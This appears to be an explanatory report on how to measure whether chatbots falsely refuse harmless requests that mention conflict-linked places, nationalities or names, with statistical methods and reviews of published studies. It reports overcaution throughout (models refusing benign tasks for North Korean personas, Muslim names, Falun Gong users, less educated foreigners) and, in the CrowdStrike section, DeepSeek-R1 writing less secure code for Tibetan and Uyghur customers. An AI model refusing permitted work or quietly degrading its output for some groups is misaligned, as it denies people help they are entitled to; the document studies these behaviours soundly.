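Recent chatbots may refuse so few harmless requests that 400 pairs are not enough to detect a gap. If the true gap is one percentage point and the chatbot treats the two versions differently in 2 per cent of pairs, a tester would need roughly 1,600 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Even if the chatbot refuses none of 400 prompts, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent.

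### Pairs that share a template

These calculations assume that the 400 pairs are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the tester wrote only 80 templates and used five wordings of each. The 20 pairs in which the chatbot refused only the conflict-linked version might then come from just four templates, and the 2 opposite pairs from a fifth. The gap would still be 4.5 points, but only four templates would support it, and one would point the other way.

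Miller recommends clustered standard errors here. The tester adds up the deviations from the average gap within each template, then squares the totals, so that five wordings with the same outcome no longer count as five separate pieces of evidence. This raises the standard error to 2.5 points and widens the interval to about −0.4 to 9.4, which includes zero. On one real reading test, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. The same problem arises if a tester compares one Gaza prompt with prompts about five other cities and counts the results as five independent pairs.

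Another solution is to draw whole templates at random, with all their wordings, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times to see how much the gap varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for paraphrased questions. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, so testers needn't program the formulas themselves.

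### Adjusting for the share of toxic prompts

Researchers who use existing collections of prompts often have no matched pairs, so unequal shares of toxic prompts can distort their comparisons between groups. Al Hasan and Biswas adjust for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of toxic and benign prompts:

P(refusal | adjusted group) = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, benign) × P(benign)

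P(toxic) and P(benign) are the shares of toxic and benign prompts in the whole collection, not in the prompts about that group.

Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of the toxic prompts about a group and 5 per cent of the benign ones, and 80 per cent of the prompts about the group are toxic. The overall refusal rate for the group is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5, or 49 per cent. If the full collection is half toxic and half benign, the group's adjusted rate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5, or 32.5 per cent.

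Al Hasan and Biswas call the difference between the two figures, here 16.5 points, the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap. The name is easy to misread, and they interpret it in two ways themselves. Their text treats it as the part of a group's refusal rate that comes from the mix of prompts. The caption to their table of results says that a positive value means the model over-protects the group. The formula supports only the first reading, because the difference can also be written as:

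(60 − 5) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 16.5

The second bracket is the share of the group's prompts that are toxic minus the share in the whole collection. If the two shares are equal, the result is zero, however harshly the model treats the group. To test whether a model treats two groups differently, a tester should compare their adjusted rates or, better, their rates on benign prompts.

Even the adjusted rate of 32.5 per cent consists mostly of refusals of toxic prompts, many of which were presumably correct. The false refusal rate is the 5 per cent on benign prompts. A test that uses only harmless prompts measures that rate directly and needs no adjustment, because no group has any toxic prompts. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether models protect some groups better than others, so they put 41 groups, including 21 nationalities,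 into 800 templates that all ask for something harmful. A higher refusal rate in their test therefore means better protection, not more false refusals.

Leaving out toxic prompts works only if the labels are right. Cui and colleagues checked their prompts with automated judges, which passed 16 per cent of the toxic ones as safe. The researchers estimated that about 1.8 per cent of the prompts they kept could be toxic. If most of those prompts concerned one group, the original problem would return. Matched prompts protect against this because every template appears with every term.

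### Errors in detecting refusals

The simplest way to find refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Cui and colleagues compared this method with labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. For one version of GPT-3.5, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 34.7 per cent, while GPT-4's labels gave 40.2 per cent. For Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, the rates were 88.0 and 88.2 per cent. A phrase search can therefore work well for one model and miss many refusals by another.

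Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models in early 2024 included an apology, but only 0 to 4 per cent did by early 2026. A tester who still searched for apologies might conclude that newer models had almost stopped refusing.

For matched prompts, counting an answer as a refusal may be worse than missing a refusal. The list of refusal phrases that Cui and colleagues used includes "It's important to note". A chatbot may well begin an answer about Gaza with that phrase and then answer in full, while it answers the same question about Lisbon directly. A tester using the list would count a refusal for Gaza and none for Lisbon, and report a gap that didn't exist.

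Most recent studies use another language model as a judge. Li and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies. The judge in *PowerBench* agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 per cent of 60 replies. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers, which agreed well on false refusals, with a kappa of 0.85. But they also report that a person inspected 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Both counts can't be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, since the person could side with at most one judge in each.

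A judge that makes the same errors for both terms will usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of refusals and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other replies. The 4.5-point gap in the worked example would then shrink to about 4.0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for this with a sample of replies that both humans and the judge have labelled. The correction is:

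true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The interval should also allow for the uncertainty in those two rates, which can be large if the human sample is small.

Errors that differ between the terms are more serious. Suppose the chatbot refuses 2 per cent of requests in both versions, and the judge again catches 90 per cent of refusals. Its false alarm rate is 4 per cent for Gaza, where replies contain more warnings, and 1 per cent for Lisbon. The measured refusal rates will be 5.7 and 2.8 per cent, a gap of nearly three points when the true rates are equal. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves errors that vary with the input to future work. In its experiments,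 the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased.

A tester can reduce the risk by having people label a random sample of replies for each term and calculating the judge's error rates for each term separately. People should also read every pair whose two replies the judge labeled differently, which is only 44 replies in the worked example, and some of the other pairs, where the judge may have missed refusals. Replacing the place name in each reply with a neutral word before anybody labels it also helps, although other details may still reveal the place.

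Sometimes the judge model refuses to assess a reply. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, the safety filter of the judge model Fanar disproportionately refused to assess replies that violated those rights. A judge might likewise refuse to assess replies about Gaza more often than replies about Lisbon. Dropping those cases would leave the two sets unmatched, so a person should label them instead.

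### Testing many terms

An operator will probably want to test dozens of places and names, and some of them will show a gap by chance. Suppose a tester tries 50 terms at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and none of them affects refusals. If the tests are independent, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one term will look significant. Reporting that term as a cause of refusals would be wrong, even if every calculation was correct.

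Martorell and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms across the 50 tests. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank ÷ 50, so the limit is 0.001 for the smallest and 0.002 for the next. The tester finds the last p-value in the ranking that falls below its limit, then accepts that result and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted results should be false alarms. The worked example's p-value of 0.00012 is below even the lowest limit, so it would pass.

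The procedure doesn't correct the size of the gaps. The largest measured gap is probably partly due to chance, so the true gap for that term is likely to be smaller. The tester should choose the terms before seeing any results, retest those with the largest gaps using new templates, and publish the gap for every term, even if it is close to zero.

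## What tests of language models have found

Several language models refuse harmless requests far more often when the prompt contains a term linked to conflict, while others answer nearly all of the same requests. Most of the models with this large difference are old, small or both, so the studies do not show how common such differences are in the chatbots that most people use now.

Tests differ in whether the place, nationality or name applies to a person in the request, the user, or a persona, which is an identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt. A model might decline to play a Saudi character but still translate a letter for a Saudi user, so a difference in refusal rates in one of these cases doesn't prove a difference in another.

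### Everyday events and 110 nationalities

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, gave four models short descriptions of events, such as a big fight with one's parents, and asked each model to name the main emotion it would feel as a person from a given country. They were studying emotional stereotypes, and the refusals were a by-product. The 7,665 events came from an international survey of people's own experiences. The researchers combined every event with each of 110 nationalities and three wordings of the persona instruction, so each nationality had a matched set of 22,995 prompts.

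Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model, refused 4.1 per cent of its roughly 2.5 million prompts. (The "3B" means 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is a rough measure of a model's size.) These were the ten nationalities it refused most often:

| Persona's country | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 27.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 14.8% |
| Iraq | 9.4% |
| Afghanistan | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | 6.3% |
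| Somalia | 6.2% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 6.0% |
| Russia | 5.7% |
| Switzerland | 5.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% |

Most of these countries have a link to war or sanctions, but Switzerland and Germany do not fit that pattern. Both are only about one point above the model's average, and Russia and Ukraine are not much higher. The evidence is much stronger for the first four. They are also why the Asia-Pacific region had the highest refusal rate, at 6.0 per cent. The region's other 18 countries average 3.9 per cent, about the same as the rest of the world.

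When answering as a North Korean, the model refused to say how it would feel when its father came home after a long illness, or when getting into a crowded bus. These events are harmless, so they can't explain the North Korean figure. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training or filters make it too cautious about certain nationalities.

Some replies counted as refusals may not have been refusals. The researchers searched for phrases that included "sorry", "don't" and "I do not", so they would have counted "I don't feel anything" or simply "sorry" as a refusal. Such errors could explain part of the 3 or 4 per cent refusal rate for most nationalities, but are unlikely to explain a rate of 27 per cent unless the model phrased its answers very differently when answering as a North Korean.

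The large gap comes from one very small model, since the other three hardly ever refused. Mistral 7B refused 246 times, Google's Gemma 2 9B seven times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini never.

Llama 3.2 3B doesn't refuse every kind of persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested it with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability, and it refused at most 0.1 per cent of prompts on any of their three tasks. They did not include nationalities, and they asked how such a person would label a text instead of telling the model to become that person. They also counted a reply as a refusal only if it began with a refusal phrase. Any of these choices could explain the low rate, so an operator who finds no refusals on one task can't assume that the model will accept every persona.

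In a study of 16 models, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The average refusal rate was 8.3 per cent for a Muslim persona and 5.6 per cent for a Christian one, but it was higher for Black and White personas, at 14.7 and 12.3 per cent. A link to conflict doesn't explain the higher rates. The models may have refused because they were asked to speak for a race.

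Newer models often refused less. On the task of rating offensive text, Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of prompts with a persona, Llama 3 8B 23 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B 6 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen models also improved, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model in the test never refused. Google's Gemma models refused more, rising from 0.2 per cent of these prompts for the original 7B model to 13 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. The personas caused almost all of Gemma 2 9B's refusals, since it refused hardly any of the same prompts without one.

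An early version of the paper by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated persona effects. They dropped that claim from the published abstract and kept the finding that certain personas increase false refusals in some models. The published wording fits their numbers better, given the results for Gemma 2.

### Computer code for Tibet and the Falun Gong

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike wrote 50 ordinary coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution", and a political detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". CrowdStrike used 121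 versions and collected five replies to each combination of task and version, for a total of 30,250 replies per model.

The main subject was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, released in January 2025. It refused 45 per cent of the requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike says that Western models almost always wrote the code. A gap that large can't be luck, and nothing in the tasks justifies a refusal. (One of the other versions said "run by the Islamic State", where a refusal would be reasonable because a terrorist organisation would get the code.)

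DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and anyone can download the model and read that reasoning. When it refused a request, its reasoning usually contained a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code. Sometimes the reasoning also included a remark that the Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might break a policy, followed by more technical work. The final answer was still a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". The firm ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

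The model also wrote worse code for some customers. Without any added details, 19 per cent of its replies contained serious security flaws. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the relative increase is 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points.

The evidence for that figure is weaker than the evidence for the refusals. Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 replies, so the 95 per cent interval for the rise is roughly 1 to 16 percentage points if the replies are independent. CrowdStrike also tried 120 versions besides the basic one. Even if none of them had an effect, one or two would probably show a rise this large by chance. The firm reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong made code significantly less secure, which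 would be better evidence, but it doesn't publish the figures for each topic.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no working login system, so anybody could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. This happened in some form every time the firm repeated the request. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. A refusal test would count both requests as answered, and a customer who can't read code might never notice the difference.

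CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with China's content rules, and that this training may have had a side effect. It says it lacks the information to confirm either idea. If the model learned to associate "Uyghurs" with bad things, the word might make its behaviour worse in general, including its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and I agree, because a developer gains little from it. The refusals for the Falun Gong could be a policy or another side effect, and outsiders can't tell which.

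CrowdStrike, which did the study, sells security products, including ones for AI systems, and advertises them on the same page as the study. It doesn't name the two Western models whose results it shows, so nobody can check that comparison directly. A language model scored the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of 85 replies that a person had also scored. Other researchers could repeat the central test, because the firm published its list of added phrases (with company names removed) and the DeepSeek model is free to download.

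### North Koreans and Americans in the same questions

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, wrote questions about an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. One set asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room or working with them. The other asked what an organisation should do, for instance about housing assistance. They sent each set to three small models, with 60 prompts per nationality.

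Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of the 60 North Korean prompts about feelings and 20 of the 60 American ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. On the prompts about what to do, it refused 58 of the North Korean prompts and 33 of the American ones, a gap of 42 percentage points. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused none.

Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because half of the second set asked about declining to help the person, and a model could reasonably object to that. But only 30 of the North Korean prompts took that form, so at least 28 of the 58 refusals were of prompts about helping. Kashif and colleagues also warn that the model may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to the nationality itself. That might explain the refusals, but it wouldn't justify them, because saying how one would feel about a North Korean neighbour doesn't transfer anything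 to anyone.

The results depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. In 20 of Llama's replies to North Korean prompts, "can't" had a curly apostrophe, but the researchers first searched only for the straight one. If they had not noticed, they would have measured a gap of 8 points instead of 42 in the second set.

The model also began some answers by saying that it was an AI. In the first set, it did so for 18 of the 40 American prompts it answered and 7 of the 17 North Korean ones. A tester who counted those replies as refusals would find a gap of 20 points instead of 38. They probably shouldn't count, since the model went on to answer, but a tester needs to decide that before looking at the results.

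Kashif and colleagues mainly studied how other researchers' tests for bias in chatbots miss refusals. These tests often discard the refusals and score only the remaining text, which removes the evidence if a model refuses most questions about North Koreans. Including the refusals didn't help, because polite refusals contain no insults. With one word list, the replies about North Koreans in the first set scored 2.16 times as badly as those about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 1.95 times as badly when they were included. In another case, including refusals did raise the score, but only because the list of hateful words included "can", which matched "I can't". A good score on a bias test is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a refusal gap.

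### Personal names

Names may matter more to users than nationalities, since people put them in letters, forms and invitations without thinking about it. The clearest result comes from 2024 and concerns Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* reports how often three sizes of the model refused non-toxic prompts that contained names associated with different groups. Here are the rates for *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024):

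| Model size | Muslim names | White names | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22% | 2% | 20 points |
| 13B | 27% | 4% | 23 points |
| 70B | 40% | 26% | 14 points |

Llama 1, which lacked the safety training, answered every prompt, so the training almost certainly caused the refusals. The largest model had the smallest gap in refusal rates, but only because it refused so many prompts with White names. It was no better for users with Muslim names, whom it refused most often. Asian surnames and names associated with Black people also had high refusal rates, from about 7 per cent with the smallest model to 40 per cent with the largest. The pattern looks more like a general sensitivity to minorities than a specific link to terrorism.

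A more recent result shows that a model can fail more often on some nationalities' names even when those names have no particular link to conflict. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models logic puzzles about people whose names came from seven nationality groups. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed to answer 46 per cent of the puzzles with Indian names and 87 per cent of those with Japanese names, which are not generally linked to conflict. When it did answer, it was about equally accurate for every group. A test that compared only Japanese and Syrian names might have found no gap, or more failures with the Japanese names.

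For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy with any group's names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y. The benchmark counts a non-answer as wrong, so a big gap in refusals would normally have caused a gap in accuracy. This suggests that most of these models treat the names nearly alike, at least in logic puzzles.

### Statements about groups

Al Hasan and Biswas gathered the largest collection of false refusals by running 21 downloadable models on four sets of English prompts. One set, ToxiGen, contains about 125,000 harmless machine-written statements about 13 groups, including Muslims and people from the Middle East. Refusal rates on these ranged from 0.6 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 50 per cent for Airavata, a small Indian model.

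Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 per cent of statements overall, with the highest rates for those about Jewish people (16.3 per cent) and Latinos (11.5 per cent). In one example, its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory.

In their text, Al Hasan and Biswas give no false refusal rates for the other groups, and their table of refusals by group shows only the effect of the prompt mix. But if the Jewish and Latino rates were the highest, the rates for Muslim and Middle Eastern statements must have been below 11.5 per cent. So in this model, the groups people most often associate with terrorism did not get the most false refusals.

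The statements differed between groups, so the prompts were not matched. Statements about Jewish people may have mentioned persecution more often, for example, and the model may have reacted to that. Many of the statements are also remarks rather than requests, so it is less clear what a good answer would be.

Refusal rates varied between versions of Meta's models in tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, although they argue that models from the same family behave alike from one generation to the next. Llama 2 7B refused 6.6 per cent of the harmless ToxiGen statements, Llama 3 8B 17.1 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B 8.6 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 2.0 per cent. An operator who upgrades to a new version therefore has reason to measure the gap again.

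### Users who say where they come from

A chatbot may learn a user's nationality from a profile, its memory of earlier conversations, or the user's messages. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how such information affects a model's answers by putting a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which their developers have since replaced.

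Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. When the biography described a less educated user from Iran or Russia, Claude refused questions about nuclear power, weapons, drugs, Judaism, the attacks of 11 September 2001, anatomy and women's health. It answered the same questions correctly for other users.

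Suspicion of Iranians could explain the first few topics on the list, but not anatomy. Many refusals were condescending, and a few mocked the user's English. In one condescending refusal, Claude told a user that the terminology seemed beyond the life experience of somebody from a small village. Country of origin also made much less difference among users with more education. Among highly educated users, Claude was less accurate for Iranians, but for Chinese users it did better than with no biography. The model seems to have reacted to a combination of poor education, foreign English and nationality, and their separate effects can't be worked out from the 11 per cent figure.

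Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies of less educated users were exaggerated because a language model wrote them. Few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. A better test would change only one plain sentence, such as from "I live in Tehran" to "I live in Lisbon".

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) comes closer to that design but varies race instead of nationality. It identifies 706 harmless prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and not for others. Some of those differences would arise by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference in refusal rates between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White (p < 0.001). Stating a nationality might have a similar effect, but that needs a separate test.

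### Harmless requests that contain hateful text

Moderators, teachers and researchers sometimes ask a chatbot to work on offensive material. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the hateful language from posts while keeping the meaning. Although this request is harmless, the posts themselves are not, so a word filter or a cautious model may well react to something other than the targeted group's name.

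The researchers sorted the posts by the kind of group they mentioned and calculated a ratio for each category:

ratio = category's share of refused posts ÷ category's share of all posts

The ratio for each category is its refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. Nationality had the highest ratio, 1.63, followed by religion (1.49) and political ideology (1.36). Gender had the lowest, 0.81. If a model refused 10 per cent of all posts, a ratio of 1.63 would mean that it refused about 16 per cent of those that mentioned a nationality.

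Im and colleagues don't break down the nationalities, so the result could come from posts about Mexicans as easily as from posts about Syrians. The models also refused more toxic posts more often, and the ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so the posts about nationalities may simply have been more toxic. One comparison suggests that toxicity doesn't fully explain the refusals. Refusal rates were highest for the collection that named the most groups, even though its refused posts were less toxic than those from the other two collections and contained swear words only about a fifth of the time.

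The English finding about nationality did not hold in every language. Im and colleagues tested five of the smaller models on French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean posts. Political ideology had a high ratio in most of these languages, while in German the models were most sensitive to race and ethnicity. Nationality had one of the lower ratios in French, and religion had a low ratio in Chinese. The posts in each language came from different collections, which may explain part of these differences.

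The count of refusals includes replies that did the rewriting but added moral advice, which other researchers would count as answers. The model that labelled the replies agreed only moderately well with people (a kappa of about 0.7), while two people agreed much better with each other (0.88).

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) had seven models complete the beginnings of questions about 171 groups, such as "Why are Afghans" or "Where do Afghans". Prompts about ethnic groups drew the most refusals and those about religious groups the fewest, whereas religion ranked near the top in the study by Im and colleagues, which used a different task. Llama 2 13B refused 72 per cent of the prompts and Falcon 7B refused none.

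Many of these prompts invite a stereotype, so a refusal may be the better response, but "Where do Afghans" could just as easily begin a question about where Afghans live. The measured rates are also rough, since one method of detecting refusals put Mistral 7B's rate at 62 per cent and another put it at 37 per cent. The two studies give no reason to expect one category, such as nationality or religion, to be the worst in every model and task.

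### Why harmful requests answer a different question

Khorramrouz and Levy swapped nationalities in requests for harmful content, such as a blog post arguing that Pakistanis don't deserve good schools. All the models they tested refused especially often when the target was Mexican, and rarely when it was American, Canadian or French. GPT-4o also often refused when the target was Chinese or Iranian.

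A model should refuse all of these requests, so refusing to insult Mexicans is correct and insulting the French is the mistake. The Iranian result is not evidence that GPT-4o discriminates against Iranians by refusing to talk about them.

The same model could still make both kinds of error. The word "Iranian" might make GPT-4o more likely to refuse any request, hateful or harmless. Or GPT-4o might have learned to recognise anti-Iranian abuse particularly well, which would not affect a request for help with an Iranian recipe. Only tests with harmless prompts can separate these explanations. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones, so a model's record on abuse is a poor guide to its false refusals. However, they compared different models, and the relationship could be different across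 groups within one model.

### Are large models from 2026 any better?

No published study appears to have tested the leading commercial models of 2026 on everyday requests that differ only in the place named, such as Gaza or Lisbon. The control requests in *PowerBench* come closer than most tests, and models refused them somewhat more often if a person came from China or one of its allies. Kashif and colleagues published a study in November 2026, but they tested compressed models with at most 8 billion parameters, which run on modest hardware.

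Some recent models still refuse many harmless biology questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on research prompts, including harmless ones about well-known proteins and published laboratory methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 per cent of the harmless prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 76.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 57.9 per cent. Most of the other models refused less than 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third, far less than the newer Opus 4.7.

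These prompts vary the topic but mention no nationalities, so they can't show whether a model refuses some nationalities more often than others. They show that a large, recent model can refuse most harmless requests in a field its developer considers dangerous. Such a model might answer a question about a protein when it comes from a laboratory in Lisbon but refuse the same question from one in Tehran. Researchers could test this by adding city names to these prompts.

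## Comparing refusals across languages and countries

Most of the tests described so far used English prompts. People ask about Gaza in Arabic, Hebrew and many other languages, and a refusal gap measured in one language may not exist in another. Some studies find more refusals outside English and others find fewer. The direction depends on the model, and many of the comparisons vary other things besides the language.

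### Separating language, location, place and translation

Suppose a user in Cairo asks a chatbot about Gaza in Arabic and gets a refusal, while a user in Frankfurt asks about Lisbon in English and gets an answer. The language, the user's location or the place in the question may have caused the refusal. If a tester produced the Arabic with translation software, clumsy wording may also have contributed.

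A small experiment can separate these causes by varying each one independently. The tester starts with harmless tasks, such as writing a birthday message, and gives four variables two values each:

- The language is English or Arabic.
- The request comes from Frankfurt or Cairo.
- The text mentions Lisbon or Gaza.
- A native speaker wrote the text, or software translated it from the other language.

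This makes 16 versions of every task, so 200 tasks need 3,200 prompts.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza and Lisbon | Language, location, type of text | Refusal gap for the place |
| Cairo and Frankfurt | The exact prompt | User's location |
| Arabic and English, both by native speakers | Location, place | Language |
| Machine-translated and native Arabic | Location, place, language | Translation quality |
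| The Gaza–Lisbon gap in Arabic and in English | Location, type of text | Whether language changes the refusal gap |

Testers can easily overlook the last comparison, which is how much a place name raises the refusal rate in each language. Suppose the chatbot refuses 1 per cent of English prompts about Lisbon and 6 per cent of those about Gaza, while in Arabic it refuses 5 and 6 per cent. Arabic speakers get more refusals overall, but naming Gaza instead of Lisbon adds only one percentage point in Arabic, compared with five in English. To measure the difference between these two gaps as precisely as either gap alone, the tester needs roughly twice as many tasks.

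A bilingual person should check that the two native versions ask for the same thing. Even then, the comparison may not isolate the effect of language, because a chatbot may infer from the Arabic that the user is Arab and react to that.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translates different parts of a prompt separately. Across four models, the estimated effect of translating one of these parts on the refusal rate ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese. Only 50 harmless prompts passed the quality checks in every version, too few to establish whether the effect differs between harmless and harmful requests.

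### Twelve locations and 13 languages

The largest comparison is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested 15 models with 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages and collected over 700,000 replies. They queried the online models through virtual private networks (VPNs) in 12 locations, which made the requests appear to come from other countries. They ran the downloadable models on their own servers.

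Models gave evasive answers to 14.3 per cent of German prompts and 24.9 per cent of Zulu prompts. German had the highest rate of open refusals, at 13.3 per cent. Adding the two together gives 27.6 per cent for German and 33.8 per cent for Zulu, which narrows the difference from 10.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Portuguese had the lowest total, at 22.4 per cent. The most restricted language would have been German if a study had counted only open refusals, and Zulu if it had counted only evasive answers.

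Russia had the highest combined rate of any location, 33.0 per cent against an average of 29.8, but only three of the eight online models answered requests from there. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest combined rate of all the models in the study (38.4 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had the lowest (20.6 per cent), was not available in Russia. Only DeepSeek answered requests from Cuba and Iran. Because the countries' averages cover different sets of models, Russia's higher rate doesn't mean that the models treated Russian users more strictly.

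Comparing a single model across locations avoids this problem. When Lipphardt and colleagues sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash statements about German politics, it refused or evaded over 50 per cent of those sent from India, about 35 per cent from Germany and about 29 per cent from Brazil. These figures probably come from only 20 statements per location, each translated into all the languages. Ten of the statements were the same everywhere, but the other ten were drawn at random and may have differed between locations. The researchers also chose to highlight this example because its results varied so much. The differences are therefore weak evidence that Gemini treats Indian users differently, though they are a good reason to repeat the test with identical prompts.

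A VPN test also differs from stating the user's location in the prompt. The researchers added a location to the prompts for one downloadable model, Qwen 2.5, and found no significant difference.

### DeepSeek as a download and as a service

Lipphardt and colleagues tested one model, DeepSeek V3, both on their own servers and through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The paper's accounts of the result are inconsistent. According to its abstract and conclusion, the local copy moderated more, but the results section gives a higher rate of evasive answers through the API (26.8 per cent) than locally (23.2 per cent). An appendix gives 26.3 per cent for the API, which is still higher than the local rate.

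The more detailed figures also support the results section. For statements about religion in China, the combined rate of refusals and evasive answers was 41.4 per cent through the API and about 24 per cent locally. Open refusals overall were about as common through the API (3.5 per cent) as locally (4 per cent).

DeepSeek may add a filter or extra instructions to its online service, which would explain the higher rate. Different software settings could also contribute. An operator should test the version its customers use, since the same model can behave differently in another deployment.

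### Why provocative queries can't give a false refusal rate

Lipphardt and colleagues chose queries they expected models to moderate, so the set mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. It includes a question about how to bully somebody into suicide, which a model should refuse, and one about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, which it should answer. The overall refusal rate therefore includes both correct and false refusals.

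Many of the queries are also opinions rather than requests. In one, a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, and Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed and explained why. The researchers counted this response as evasive because the model did not go along with the user's view, but it is a direct reply by the definition used for false refusals.

Their own classifier may have made this worse. To train it, they used replies to unsafe prompts as examples of evasion and replies to safe prompts, such as a remark about sunny weather, as examples of normal answers. A classifier could learn to separate these by subject without learning to recognise evasion. It flagged 54 per cent of replies as evasive, while the two commercial models used as judges flagged about 16 and 17 per cent. Two people who checked over 12,000 classifications agreed with it 91 per cent of the time, but they presumably used the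 same broad definition. The final label combined the results from all three judges, which limits the effect.

The researchers published their queries and the replies, so someone could label the harmless queries and calculate how often they were refused. As with OR-Bench, that rate would apply only to provocative questions.

### English and Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, used much milder prompts. They wrote 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [person] is known for...", and filled the slot with descriptions of social groups. They then translated the prompts into Swahili with Google Translate, which gave 4,900 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

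Prompts about race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. The paper reports a refusal rate of 17.8 per cent for "Black person", but that figure is probably a share of all refusals, since 30 out of 169 is 17.8 per cent and no whole number out of 50 prompts gives that rate. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts about a Black person, or 60 per cent.

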